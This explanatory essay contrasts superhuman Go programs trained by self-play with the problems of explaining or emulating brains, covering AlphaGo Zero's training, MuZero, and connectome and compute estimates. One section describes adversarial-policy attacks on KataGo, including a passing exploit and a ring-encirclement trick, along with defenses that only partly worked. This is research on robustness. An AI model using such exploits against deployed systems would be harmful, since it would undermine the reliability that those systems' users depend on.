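# Why mastering a board game differs from reverse-engineering or recreating the human brain

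## What does it mean to master a game, to explain a brain and to recreate one?

Mastering a board game, explaining how a brain works and building a copy of a brain are separate problems, though discussions of artificial intelligence (AI) often treat them as one. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the London company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go, 4–1 in Seoul, as Taylor recounts in *The Concept of ‘Cat Face’* (2016). DeepMind's later Go programs were even stronger and learned only by playing against themselves. Some people took this as a sign that machines would soon master anything complex. Others replied that a brain is a far harder problem than a game.

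That reply can mean several things, because researchers who work on the brain have different goals. Telling them apart takes a little knowledge of Go and neuroscience.

### Some basics of Go and of the brain

In Go, two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the intersections of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones never move once placed, but a player captures and removes an opposing stone, or a connected group of them, by occupying every empty point next to it. The game ends when both players pass. Under Chinese rules, each player then counts their stones on the board plus the empty points those stones surround, White adds a fixed number of points to compensate for moving second, and the higher total wins. Both players can see the whole board, and chance plays no part.

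Go is difficult because a game can unfold in so many ways. In *How the Computer Beat the Go Master*, written for Scientific American during the Seoul match, the neuroscientist Christof Koch estimated that a player has about 250 possible moves per turn over about 150 turns. That gives 250¹⁵⁰, or roughly 10³⁶⁰, lines of play. Chess, with about 35 moves per turn over 80 turns, has around 10¹²³. The observable universe holds only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. No computer can check every line, so a strong player, human or computer, has to judge which few moves deserve attention.

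A brain works through neurons, cells that pass electrical and chemical signals to one another. A human brain has 86 billion of them, according to *How far are we from a human brain simulation* (Muir, 2026). A neuron that receives enough input fires a spike, an electrical pulse that lasts about a thousandth of a second. The spike travels to the neuron's synapses, the junctions where it affects other neurons, usually by releasing a chemical. A connectome is a map of a nervous system's neurons and the synapses between them. The wiring keeps changing, which neuroscientists call plasticity. Experience strengthens some synapses and weakens others, and connections grow and disappear. Neuromodulators, chemicals such as dopamine, alter how whole groups of neurons respond, so the same wiring can behave differently at different times.

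Researchers measure the brain's wiring and its activity with different methods. To map a connectome, they chemically preserve a dead brain, cut it into slices often tens of nanometers thick, and image the slices, usually with an electron microscope. Software then traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its errors. Neural recording, which measures activity, requires a living animal and uses electrodes or fluorescent molecules that brighten or dim as neurons fire. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes datasets that combine structure and activity from the same individual as exceptionally rare.

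### Four different goals

One goal is to play a game better than people do. AlphaGo achieved this in Seoul when it beat Lee Sedol, and the match score was enough to prove it. DeepMind did not need to know how Lee chooses his moves, and did not learn this from beating him.

Reverse-engineering a brain means understanding how it works well enough to explain and predict what it does. The roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons in its usual form, is a favorite subject. Researchers can use optogenetics, a technique that switches chosen neurons on or off with light, while they watch how other neurons respond. Some propose doing this systematically until they know how each neuron's output depends on its input. The result would be knowledge they could publish without building anything.

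Emulating a brain means running a model that reproduces the causal processes inside it. An emulated fruit fly would have counterparts to a real fly's neurons and synapses. When it tasted simulated sugar, it would begin to feed because the same chain of neurons had fired as in a real fly.

Finally, engineers can try to build a machine with a brain's abilities without copying the brain's circuits. Language models, which are programs that learn to continue text, were built this way and can write working computer code.

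Someone can reach one of these goals and miss the others. A physiologist can explain how a heart pumps without being able to make one. A team might copy every neuron of a fly correctly and still be unable to say why the fly turns left. The copy would be easier to experiment on than the fly, though, and some researchers want emulations for that reason. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* presents emulation as a tool for studying the solutions that evolved in nature, with the copy built first and understood later. Whether a team could build the copy without already understanding much of how the brain works is one of the main points in dispute.

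### Simulation and emulation

Many writers use "simulation" and "emulation" interchangeably, but Zanichelli and colleagues separate them, following a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. They define a simulation as a model that, given the same inputs and starting conditions, matches the target system's outputs without necessarily reproducing the internal causes behind them. An emulation produces those outputs through the same internal causes as the original, at a chosen level of biological detail.

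The chosen level of detail can vary widely. A modeler might represent each neuron as a single unit that adds up its inputs and fires past a threshold. Another might model the ion channels, the pores through which charged particles enter and leave the cell, or even individual molecules. Nobody yet knows how much detail a faithful copy needs, and Zanichelli and colleagues consider this an experimental question.

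Suppose someone trains a language model on everything that one person wrote in a diary. The model may reproduce the writer's style and opinions convincingly. But if it is asked about a childhood event that the diary never mentions, it will most likely invent a memory, whereas an emulation of the writer's brain would recall the event or report that it had no memory of it. A diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the brain that produced it, so many different internal workings would fit the same pages. A good imitation alone is therefore weak evidence of an emulation.

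Models can also fall between simulation and emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues grade them on features such as wiring, cell types, plasticity and neuromodulation. At the simulation end, the connections are artificial, all neurons are of one type and nothing changes with experience. A model at the other end has a complete and verified connectome, diverse cell types, connections that grow and disappear, and several neuromodulator systems that interact. They call a model that meets the minimum requirements for emulation a "minimal brain emulation". Meeting those requirements does not make a model accurate, and they measure accuracy separately. They reserve "whole brain" for models that include at least 90% of a brain's neurons.

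By these definitions AlphaGo is not even a simulation of Lee Sedol. A simulation would have to reproduce Lee's moves, including the bad ones.

### Where the claim comes from

The argument that brains will delay progress in AI is older than AlphaGo. In 2011 Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves published the essay *The Singularity Isn't Near* in MIT Technology Review. The singularity is a hypothetical point at which machines surpass human abilities and the future becomes impossible to predict. The inventor Ray Kurzweil had forecast it for about 2045. Allen and Greaves accepted that it might happen one day, but not that soon.

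AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* sets out Allen and Greaves's argument that human-level AI needs software as well as fast hardware, and that there are three ways to get the software: understand the brain in detail, duplicate it, or build something equivalent from scratch. They expected none of these to work by 2045. They thought understanding had barely begun and that brain science advances irregularly, through discoveries such as plasticity that nobody can schedule. Duplicating the brain would require a good scan and knowledge of how the scanned parts behave. Building an equivalent from scratch depended on AI research, which seemed to them far from the goal and not speeding up enough to reach it.

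Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* quotes the comparison they used to make their point about duplication. To simulate a bird in flight, "simply having a complete diagram of bird anatomy isn't sufficient". One also has to know how everything functions together.

All three forecasts rested on what Allen and Greaves called the complexity brake. As scientists study a natural system more deeply, they need more specialized knowledge to describe it and have to extend their theories further. In the central passage, which Kling reprints in *The Complexity Brake*, Allen and Greaves wrote that a computer has billions of identical transistors in regular arrays, but evolution and environment have refined every circuit of the brain individually. They concluded that understanding the brain's structure was "getting harder as we learn more". One reader of Kling's post objected that science sometimes makes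 things simpler, as when Newton simplified a world that had looked hopelessly complex. Another answered that Newton had exposed complexity that nobody had known was there. Both views have historical support, which is a reason to treat the brake as a pattern that often holds and not as a law.

A more serious weakness is that Allen and Greaves describe slow progress only in qualitative terms, as AI Impacts notes, and such a description cannot show that a goal will stay out of reach until a particular year. The complexity brake applies directly to understanding a brain, and to duplicating one if duplication requires understanding. To extend it to machines built from scratch, Allen and Greaves needed a further premise, excerpted in *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011), that advanced software "requires a prior scientific understanding of the foundations of human cognition". AlphaGo already fits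 badly with that premise, though only for one game, and engineers have since gone much further without a theory of the brain than the essay allowed. Kurzweil instead disputed the claim that every circuit is unique, arguing that the genome is too small to specify each one separately.

Allen also founded the Allen Institute in Seattle, which published Muir's article in May 2026. Muir reports that scientists could re-create the brain function of a small animal within several years, and that emulation of a human brain might happen "in our lifetime". This outlook is much more hopeful than that of the 2011 essay, though it does not set 2045 as a deadline.

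Neuroscientists disagreed about what AlphaGo meant. Koch, then president of the Allen Institute for Brain Science, was impressed. He saw nothing new in the program's individual algorithms and credited self-play, training in which a program learns from games against itself or its earlier versions. In Scientific American, he suggested that this might be "the beating heart of any intelligent system". He expected related methods to spread to medicine, finance and robotics, wherever there was enough labeled data. These remarks were about building intelligent machines. Explaining brains is a different problem, and Koch told Physics Today's *Q&A* that even the brain of a worm or a fly has vastly more degrees of freedom (independent ways in which a system can vary) than the systems physicists study.

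Tomaso Poggio, a neuroscientist at MIT who had helped train DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis, was much less enthusiastic. In November 2017, after DeepMind had produced a version of its Go program that learned without human games, he said that Go programs and self-driving cars had brought human intelligence no closer. MIT Technology Review's *Despite All Our Fancy AI, Solving Intelligence Remains “the Greatest Problem in Science”* (2017) quotes him as saying, "These systems are pretty dumb." He thought that nobody knew how to make a general intelligence, and that "gluing together" programs that each do one thing would not produce one. He expected the next breakthroughs to come from neuroscience. His objection to gluing separate programs together is fair, but it leaves open whether a single system could learn many tasks at once.

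In *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence*, Hassabis et al. (2017) called building human-level AI a daunting task, because the space of possible designs is vast and probably very few of them would work. They recommended studying the human brain for ideas, as the only existing proof that such an intelligence is possible. Engineers can follow this advice without copying the brain or explaining all of it.

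### The claim and its three grounds

People now argue that the brain is a harder problem than Go because of its scale, unknown structure and open-endedness. The claim draws on all these arguments, but neither Koch nor Poggio made it explicitly.

The easiest difference to describe is scale. A Go board has 361 points, each empty or holding a black or white stone, and a person can copy down a position in a few minutes. A human brain has tens of billions of neurons, and their activity changes from one millisecond to the next. But scale alone doesn't show that a brain is impossible to explain or recreate, since the number of possible Go games also made mastering Go look hopeless.

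The structure of a brain is also largely unknown. The rules of Go fit on a page, and a computer can work out the exact result of any move. Nobody has such rules for a brain, and Zanichelli and colleagues report that no method has yet recorded the individual spikes of more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once, in any species. The brain's rules may not be simple, either. In *Evolving our way to artificial intelligence*, a response to the Go victory published in The Conversation, a researcher who evolves digital brains argued that Darwinian evolution "cobbled together" the brain without a simple building plan, so no simple algorithm will explain it. That is reasonable but not certain, because evolution also produced the genetic code, which fits in a small table.

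The tasks also differ in how open-ended they are. A task is open-ended if nobody has fixed its possible situations, actions and measures of success in advance. The rules of Go fix all three. In everyday life, people meet situations that no one listed beforehand, and they often have to decide what counts as doing well. Scientists who study brains have a related problem, because they have no final score to show whether an explanation is complete or a copy is faithful. Zanichelli and colleagues name the lack of standard evaluation criteria as one of the main obstacles in their field.

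These reasons matter more for some goals than for others. Unknown structure is an obstacle for people who want to explain or emulate a brain, but much less of one for engineers who only want to match its abilities. Open-endedness is a problem for both groups. The strongest version of the argument is that AlphaGo and its successors had complete rules, as many practice games as their computers could play, and an exact result for each game. People trying to explain or emulate a brain have none of these and face a far larger system, and engineers trying to match its abilities must still handle tasks without fixed rules or a score. If that is right, mastery of Go gives little reason to expect that people will soon achieve any of these goals.

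## How did a program master Go by playing itself, and how complete is that mastery?

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned Go only by playing against itself. After three days of training, it won all 100 games of a match against the program that had defeated Lee Sedol.

Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, recalls that the AlphaGo that played in Seoul learned first from games between human experts and then from hundreds of thousands of games against itself. It used two neural networks, one to suggest moves and the other to estimate who would win. A neural network turns an input into an output through layers of simple arithmetic, and training adjusts the numbers in that arithmetic, called parameters, until the outputs improve. AlphaGo combined the two networks using tree search, which looks ahead through possible moves and replies before choosing a move.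 It did not simply copy its human examples, and Move 37 of the second game against Lee looked like a mistake to professional commentators at first.

In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained the program without human games. They also replaced the two networks with one and started it from random parameters, so its first games were nonsense.

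### One network and a search

The network's input is a board position, written s, encoded as 17 grids of 19 by 19 points. Eight grids mark where the current player's stones are now and where they were on the last seven turns, another eight do the same for the opponent, and one records which color moves next. The history is necessary because Go forbids certain repetitions of earlier positions, and those positions can't be determined from the current board alone.

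From this input the network computes two outputs:

(p, v) = f_θ(s)

Here f is the network and θ stands for its parameters. The output p is a list of 362 probabilities, one for each point on the board and one for passing, that gives an initial estimate of which moves are worth playing. The output v is a number between −1 (a loss) and 1 (a win) that estimates the result for the player about to move.

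The program does not play directly from p. Before each move it runs a tree search of 1,600 simulations, which takes about 0.4 seconds. Each simulation starts at the current position and follows a line of moves and replies until it reaches a position that is new to the search. For every move a in a position s, the search keeps three numbers: the probability P(s, a) that the network gave the move, the number of visits N(s, a) that the move has had so far, and the average value Q(s, a) of the positions that followed it. At each step the simulation takes the move with the highest total of

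Q(s, a) + c_puct · P(s, a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

where N(s) is the number of visits to all moves from s together, and c_puct is a constant that sets how much the search explores. The first part favors moves that have worked well. The second part favors moves to which the network gave a high probability, and it shrinks as the visits to a move add up.

Suppose a position has had 100 visits and c_puct is 1. Move A has a probability of 0.5, an average value of 0.10 and 80 visits, so its total is 0.10 + 0.5 × 10/81, or about 0.16. Move B has a probability of 0.1, an average value of 0.05 and only 4 visits, so its total is 0.05 + 0.1 × 10/5 = 0.25. The next simulation therefore tries B. If B leads to good positions, its average value rises and it receives more visits; otherwise the search soon returns to A.

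When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it once. The network's output p gives the starting probabilities for the moves from that position, and its output v is used to update the average values of all the moves that led there. Earlier versions of AlphaGo also played such positions out to the end of the game with fast, crude moves, but AlphaGo Zero evaluates them with the network alone.

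After 1,600 simulations, the program turns the visit counts into a second list of move probabilities, called π. In the first 30 moves of a training game, a move with 400 of the 1,600 visits gets a probability of one quarter, and the program picks its move at random according to these probabilities, which keeps the games varied. After that, it always plays the most visited move. Silver and colleagues also added random noise to the starting probabilities so that the search could try moves the network had ruled out.

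The probabilities in π are usually much better than those in p because they account for the moves that follow. For example, the network may give a high probability to a natural-looking move that loses six stones two turns later. The search finds the loss and shifts its visits to other moves.

### What the program learns from a game

At the end of a game, the program counts the score and labels every position with the winner, z. The label is +1 if the player about to move in that position went on to win, and −1 if that player lost. Each position is now an exercise with two model answers, the search probabilities π and the result z. Training adjusts the parameters so as to reduce a quantity called the loss, which is the program's objective, the measurable quantity that a learning system is trained to improve:

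l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The term (z − v)² measures how wrong the predicted result was. If the network gave a position a value of 0.2 and the player won, the term is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. With a prediction of 0.9, it would be 0.01.

The term −π · log p measures how far the network's probabilities are from those of the search. It is the sum of each move's probability in π times the logarithm of its probability in p, with the sign reversed. In a position with only three moves, p might be 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, while the search produces a π of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7. With natural logarithms, the term is then about 1.83. If training changes p to 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, it falls to about 0.89. The lowest possible value for this π is about 0.80, when p equals π.

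The last term, c‖θ‖², is the sum of the squares of all the parameters, multiplied by a small constant c, which Silver and colleagues set to 0.0001. It keeps the parameters small, which discourages the network from memorizing chance details of particular games, and like the rest of the formula, it uses no human moves.

The network and the search improve each other. As p moves toward π, the search starts from better guesses and spends fewer simulations on bad moves, and as v moves toward z, it evaluates new positions more accurately. The improved search then produces a better π and stronger games, which the network trains on next. The process can start from random parameters because even then, simulations near the end of a game reach finished positions, which the rules score exactly. Later rounds of training carry this information back to earlier and earlier positions.

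There is no mathematical guarantee that a large network will improve at every round, and earlier researchers had warned that such training might cycle without progress or erase old skills. Silver and colleagues therefore tested the network after every 1,000 training steps. A new version had to win more than 55% of 400 games against the current best before it could generate further training games, and in practice learning went smoothly.

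### Three days and forty days

In the three-day run, AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games. After three hours it played greedily for captures, as human beginners do. By 19 hours its games showed the basics of territory and of life and death (which groups of stones can escape capture). It worked out many of the standard corner sequences that professionals use, and later preferred some that professionals had not known. Humans learn about ladders (long chasing captures that can cross the whole board) early on, but AlphaGo Zero understood them only late in its training.

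After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero overtook the version that had beaten Lee Sedol. At 72 hours, Silver and colleagues played the two programs against each other under the conditions used in Seoul, with two hours of thinking time each, and AlphaGo Zero won 100–0. It ran on four of Google's specialized AI chips, while its opponent ran on 48.

Assuming about 200 moves per game, AlphaGo Zero's 4.9 million games against itself contained about 980 million moves. The program ran 1,600 simulations for each move, so it followed roughly 1.6 trillion simulated lines of play, most of which stopped well before the end of a game. At 0.4 seconds a move, playing the games one after another would have taken more than 12 years, so around 1,500 had to run at the same time. A person who played ten games a day for 50 years would play about 180,000, less than 4% of AlphaGo Zero's total.

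Yet 1.6 trillion is tiny compared with Koch's estimate of 10³⁶⁰ lines of play. The network had to learn patterns that also held in new positions, and it did.

A second run used a network with twice as many main processing blocks and lasted about 40 days, with 29 million games. This version beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11. AlphaGo Master had nearly the same design but was first trained on human games, and it had won all 60 of its online games against top professionals in January 2017.

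Silver and colleagues also measured how much of the program's strength came from search. They used Elo ratings, on which a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. The 40-day program was rated 5,185. Its network alone, always playing the move with the highest p, was rated 3,055, slightly below the early version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015. So the network chose moves very well without search, but the program was far beyond human players only when it could also look ahead, which requires exact rules.

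### Playing well and predicting people

To see what human examples would have contributed, Silver and colleagues trained another network of the same design on amateur games from an online Go server. They then tested how often each network correctly predicted the moves played in professional games. The human-trained network was right 54.3% of the time, compared with 49.0% for AlphaGo Zero's network after the three-day run and 51.3% after the 40-day run.

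The human-trained network was therefore the better model of how people play, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within the first 24 hours of training.

The self-play network did predict the winners of human games more accurately than the human-trained network. Its error was 0.177 after three days, compared with 0.207 for the human-trained network; calling every game even would give an error of 0.25. (One sentence in the preprint states the reverse, but its table clearly shows these errors.) Predicting the winner depends on how good a position is, whereas predicting the next move depends on how the player judges it.

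Mastering a task is thus different from modeling the people who do it, and here the two differed under nearly ideal conditions for comparison, with the same network design and the same game. They still overlapped, since AlphaGo Zero agreed with professionals on about half of their moves without having seen any of their games. This is probably because many positions have one or two clearly good moves, which any strong player will find. Such agreement therefore reveals very little about the brains of Go players, though it is evidence about the game itself.

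### What the method required

Silver and colleagues list the knowledge of Go that they gave the program. Their list and the training procedure show what self-play relied on:

- AlphaGo Zero had the exact rules, which served as a free simulator, a program that says what follows from any action, so that trials need not be run in the world. Every one of the 1,600 simulations before a move used it, and it never gave a wrong answer.
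- The program had a full view of the board, and the only uncertainty was about what the opponent would do.
- Each game had an unambiguous result. The team had to take some care over this, because human scoring rules are not well defined when a game stops before the players have settled their boundaries. For training they used Tromp-Taylor scoring, a rule set that gives a score for any arrangement of stones.
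- The opponent was always of matching strength, because it was a copy of the program. Beginners who face only champions lose every game and get little information about which of their moves were better. This works in a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss.
- Training could restart as often as necessary. A lost game cost a little computing time and damaged nothing.

The designers also gave the network a grid-shaped input to match the board, and they turned each training position into eight by rotating and reflecting it, which doesn't change a position's meaning in Go. They gave the program no other knowledge of Go. They did use knowledge about learning, taking the network's architecture from image recognition and tuning the search settings on a preliminary run.

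Some of these aids turned out to be helpful but not essential. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, applied a more general version called AlphaZero to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. They explain that Go suits the kind of network they used, which applies the same small pattern detectors everywhere on the board. The rules of Go are the same at every point, captures depend on neighboring points, the board is symmetrical, a move just places a stone, and the only results are a win and a loss. Chess suits the network less well because pawns move in one direction only, a queen can cross the board in one move, and many games are drawn.

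AlphaZero still learned chess without the rotated positions or the 55% test for new versions. Within four hours of training it was stronger than Stockfish, then a world-champion chess program, and in a 100-game match it won 28, drew 72 and lost none. It also beat the leading shogi program, Elmo, by 90 wins to 8 with 2 draws, and a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days by 60 to 40. The training was fast partly because it used 5,000 specialized chips to generate games.

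Hassabis says AlphaZero can master any two-player game of perfect information. That claim goes beyond the three games in the paper, though the method contains nothing specific to them. DeepMind used the same learning procedure for all three games but trained a separate program for each, and the one that plays chess cannot play Go.

The exact rules look like the hardest requirement to meet outside games, and DeepMind's next program, MuZero, partly removed it. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes how MuZero searches using only its own predictions, without using the rules. One part of its network turns an observation, such as the Go board or a video game screen, into a list of numbers called a hidden state. Another part takes a hidden state and a possible action, and predicts the next hidden state and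 any immediate reward. A third part computes p and v from a hidden state, much as in AlphaZero.

Training requires only that the predicted rewards, values and moves be accurate. The hidden state does not have to resemble the real board, and it may not contain anything like the rules as a person would write them. A program can therefore plan very well with a model that explains little about the system it is dealing with.

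In Go, MuZero slightly exceeded AlphaZero's strength. It also learned 57 Atari video games, and its median score across them was about 20 times that of human testers. During training, though, it still relied on a working copy of each game, which ran outside the program and returned the next screen and the points scored after each action. MuZero trained on 20 billion screens of each Atari game, which is more than ten years of continuous play at the console's 60 screens a second. A version designed to reuse its experience trained on only 200 million screens per game, or about 39 days of play, and reached a median of about seven times the human score.

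MuZero's designers don't have to write the rules into the search, but the program still needs something that follows those rules, responds to a very large number of actions and returns a score. Schrittwieser and colleagues note that their method does not directly address games with hidden information, such as poker, and they left chance events for later work. In Atari games, where the learned model was probably less accurate than in Go, extra search helped only slightly and stopped helping at around 100 simulations.

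### Is Go really mastered?

In ordinary games, programs trained by self-play are far better at Go than people are. They do not play perfectly, and they can lose badly to an opponent who knows their weaknesses.

Perfect play would require solving the game, which means proving what result follows when both sides make the best moves. Go has about 10¹⁷⁰ possible positions, and nobody is close to solving it on the full board. Even the 9-by-9 board that beginners use still produces surprises. KataGo, a free program that learns by self-play and is among the world's strongest, has produced reference books of openings for that board. *KataGo 9x9 Opening Books update* (2026), an announcement on a Go forum, reports that most opening lines considered drawn have stayed that way since the 2024 edition, but that evaluations of some other variations have changed much more.

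Researchers found a more surprising weakness in KataGo when they trained programs specifically to beat it, instead of measuring how well it plays on average. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program much as AlphaZero was trained, but against a fixed copy of KataGo instead of against itself. The program learned only from its own moves, and its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The attackers could query the network as often as they liked, which is realistic because anyone can download it.

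Their first attacker beat KataGo in 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. It needed about 0.1% of the computing used to train KataGo. KataGo passed in a position a human would count as winning, the attacker passed too, and a few loose stones made the attacker the winner under Tromp-Taylor scoring. Someone could reasonably object that this attack exploits the scoring rather than the play.

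Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing early and trained a new attacker, which exposed a real error in KataGo's play. The attacker gets KataGo to form a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring. KataGo defends the ring too late and loses a large part of the board. The attacker won more than 97% of games against KataGo with enough search to be superhuman, although training the attacker took less than 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. When KataGo ran ten million simulations per move, the attacker still won 72% of games.

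The attacker is a terrible Go player. Tony Wang, a researcher on the project and a novice at Go, beat it convincingly, according to *Human games*, a page on the research project's website. Yet the attacker beats KataGo, which beats top professionals. Human experts can also learn the ring attack and use it to beat superhuman programs consistently without a computer's help. *Vision transformer*, another page on the site, reports that the attack works against several other leading programs, including Leela Zero and FineArt.

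Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three remedies in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, including the obvious one of training KataGo to defend against the trick.

KataGo's developer had already begun the first remedy in December 2022 by starting a small share of its self-play games from positions typical of the ring attack. KataGo learned to stop the original attacker, but Tseng and colleagues trained new attackers that beat it. One used a different trick, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then cannot recapture because of the rule against repeated positions. For the second remedy, they spent nine rounds training KataGo against the latest attacker and then the attacker against the improved KataGo. The final KataGo defended well against all the earlier attackers, but not against the last one or against an attacker trained separately.

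| Version of KataGo | KataGo's simulations per move | Games won by the attacker | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, no special defense | 4,096 | 97% | Tseng and colleagues |
| 2022, no special defense | 10 million | 72% | Wang and colleagues |
| December 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 65% | Tseng and colleagues |
| May 2024, trained on more such positions | 65,536 | 56% | Tseng and colleagues |
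| After nine rounds, against the last attacker | 65,536 | 42% | Tseng and colleagues |
| After nine rounds, against a separate attacker | 512 | 81% | Tseng and colleagues |

The defenses helped somewhat. *Beyond the Board*, an account of the work by the research organization FAR.AI, reports that the attacker with 65% in the table won only 27% of games when the December 2023 version ran 65,536 simulations a move. The project page *Iterated adversarial training* reports that the separate attacker's win rate fell from 81% to 4% at 4,096 simulations. More search and more training make the attacks harder and require the attacker to use more computation. But a program far better than any human should not lose even a quarter of its games to a trick that people can explain to a novice.

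The third remedy was to use a transformer, a kind of network that can relate distant points on the board directly. The programs that had lost to the ring attack all used convolutional networks, which combine information from small patches of the board, and this might make a large ring hard to recognize. Tseng and colleagues trained a transformer-based Go program that reached professional level, but it also lost to the ring attack. KataGo now supports transformers, though this experiment gives little reason to expect that they will fix the weakness on their own.

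With the network design ruled out, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play caused the blind spot. A perfectly matched opponent made learning efficient, but a program that only plays opponents with its own strength and way of evaluating positions may never explore the situations that both misjudge. The researchers reached this explanation by elimination and did not test it directly, though it is plausible because a copy that also misses the danger to a ring is unlikely to attack one.

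People still have little chance against KataGo in normal play. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, the world's top-ranked player, won a three-game match against it 2–1, but only with a handicap. *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a report in the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报, explains that Shin started with an advantage of two stones, worth about 17 points. He had five hours of thinking time plus 30 seconds a move, whereas KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not compute during his turns. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* calls Shin the first human to defeat KataGo, but other people had already beaten it with the ring attack.

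Shin lost the first game heavily and won the second by 4.5 points. *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* (강, 2026) reports that Shin won the third by 11.5. If the head start was worth 17 points, KataGo still outscored Shin by about 12 points in the second game and between 5 and 6 in the third. Shin seems to have won without any trick. In the second game, Shin chose an opening that settled much of the board early, which left KataGo less room to catch up, and then played the endgame accurately. At that speed, KataGo's lead over the best human player in ordinary play appears to be worth roughly two stones, though three games are too few to measure it well.

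## Is the brain harder only because it is bigger?

People who say that a brain is bigger than Go may mean that it has more possible states, that a full description of it would be longer, or that the description would take more work to obtain. The number of states is easy to quote, but it is the least useful of the three for judging how hard a problem is.

### Counting states

A deck of 52 cards has about 10⁶⁸ possible orders, but a computer using merge sort, a standard method, can sort it with at most 249 comparisons between two cards. The same short procedure works for every order, so there is no need to consider them one by one. Go's 10¹⁷⁰ positions are harder to handle because nobody knows a shortcut to perfect play, but AlphaGo Zero still needed to examine only a tiny fraction of them. The biologist Cyrus Levinthal noticed something similar in proteins, which often fold within seconds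 despite having astronomically many possible shapes.

Counting states can also rank problems in the wrong order of difficulty. If each of the worm's 302 neurons could only be on or off, its nervous system would have 2³⁰² states, or about 10⁹¹. Go has far more, yet programs have beaten the best Go players for a decade, while nobody has produced a faithful emulation of the worm. Real neurons have more than two states, so the true count is higher, but how much higher depends on how finely we divide each neuron's activity.

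The worm is also small by the other two measures, so size can't be the only thing that makes brains difficult.

### How long is the description?

The rules of Go fit on a page, and 72 bytes can record any arrangement of stones on the board. The closest thing to a full description of a brain that researchers know how to obtain is a list of its connections.

If each of the 86 billion neurons in a human brain had its own number, each number would take up 37 bits, since 36 bits allow only about 69 billion different numbers. In Edge's *One Half an Argument*, Ray Kurzweil puts the number of connections at 100 trillion. Recording the target of each one would take 3,700 trillion bits, or about 460 terabytes. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a forum post, allows another 1,000 bits per neuron for properties such as its firing threshold, but this would add only about 11 terabytes.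 The same calculation gives roughly 110 megabytes for an adult fruit fly, with its 50 million synapses, and 7 kilobytes for the worm, with about 6,200.

A data center can easily store a 460-terabyte list of connections, but nobody has that list, and researchers have to measure the connections from images. Axons, the fibers that carry a neuron's spikes to other neurons, can be as thin as about 50 nanometers. To follow the thinnest ones and identify synapses, researchers want voxels (three-dimensional pixels) 10 to 20 nanometers across. At 10 nanometers, a cubic millimeter of brain contains 10¹⁵ voxels.

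The table shows what this means for the five species that brain-emulation researchers study most. The neuron counts, volumes and all the mouse and human estimates come from *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), a website that summarizes their longer report. The image sizes for the three small animals are calculated from their volumes, at one byte per voxel.

| Animal | Neurons | Volume (mm³) | Image data at 10 nm | Computer needed to run a model |
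|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | about 300 | 0.002 | 2 terabytes | one GPU |
| Larval zebrafish | about 100,000 | 0.08 | 80 terabytes | no estimate, because the synapse count is uncertain |
| Adult fruit fly | about 140,000 | 0.04 | 40 terabytes | one GPU |
| Mouse | about 70 million | 420–460 | about 0.5 exabytes | 1–2 terabytes of memory, 5–10 petaFLOP/s |
| Human | about 86 billion | 1–1.5 million | 1–1.4 zettabytes | 1–3 petabytes of memory, about 10 exaFLOP/s |

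An exabyte is a million terabytes, and a zettabyte is a thousand exabytes. GPUs are the chips that do most AI computing. A petaFLOP/s is 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations per second, and an exaFLOP/s is a thousand times that.

The images of a human brain would take up about 2.5 million times as much space as the list of connections researchers want to extract from them. In their full report, Zanichelli and colleagues allow two bytes per voxel, which doubles the image data, and estimate the world's total digital storage in 2025 at around 16 zettabytes. Existing compression methods can shrink such images 128-fold without making neurons harder to trace, which would reduce the data for a human brain to about 10 exabytes. Large commercial data centers already hold several exabytes.

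### Could a computer run the model?

The computing estimates depend on how much biological detail a model includes. In the simpler version considered by Zanichelli and colleagues, neurons add up their inputs and fire when the total passes a threshold. Their more complex version divides each neuron into five compartments with ion channels. Both versions leave out lasting changes in synapses, so neither could form new memories. Because the necessary level of detail is unknown, Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap gave a range of 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ operations per second for the human brain. The estimates are rough even for a single level of detail. One figure caption in the 2025 report gives about 0.1 petaFLOP/s for the mouse, at least 50 times less than the figure on the website.

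If the estimates in the table are about right, existing computers are large enough to run a model of a human brain. The American supercomputer El Capitan has 5.4 petabytes of fast memory, enough to hold the model. Its speed of 1.74 exaFLOP/s is below the requirement, but that figure is for more precise arithmetic than the model needs, so the actual shortfall is smaller. Colossus, a cluster that xAI built from 100,000 AI chips, could in theory exceed 100 exaFLOP/s, ten times the requirement. By 2026, companies were running even larger clusters.

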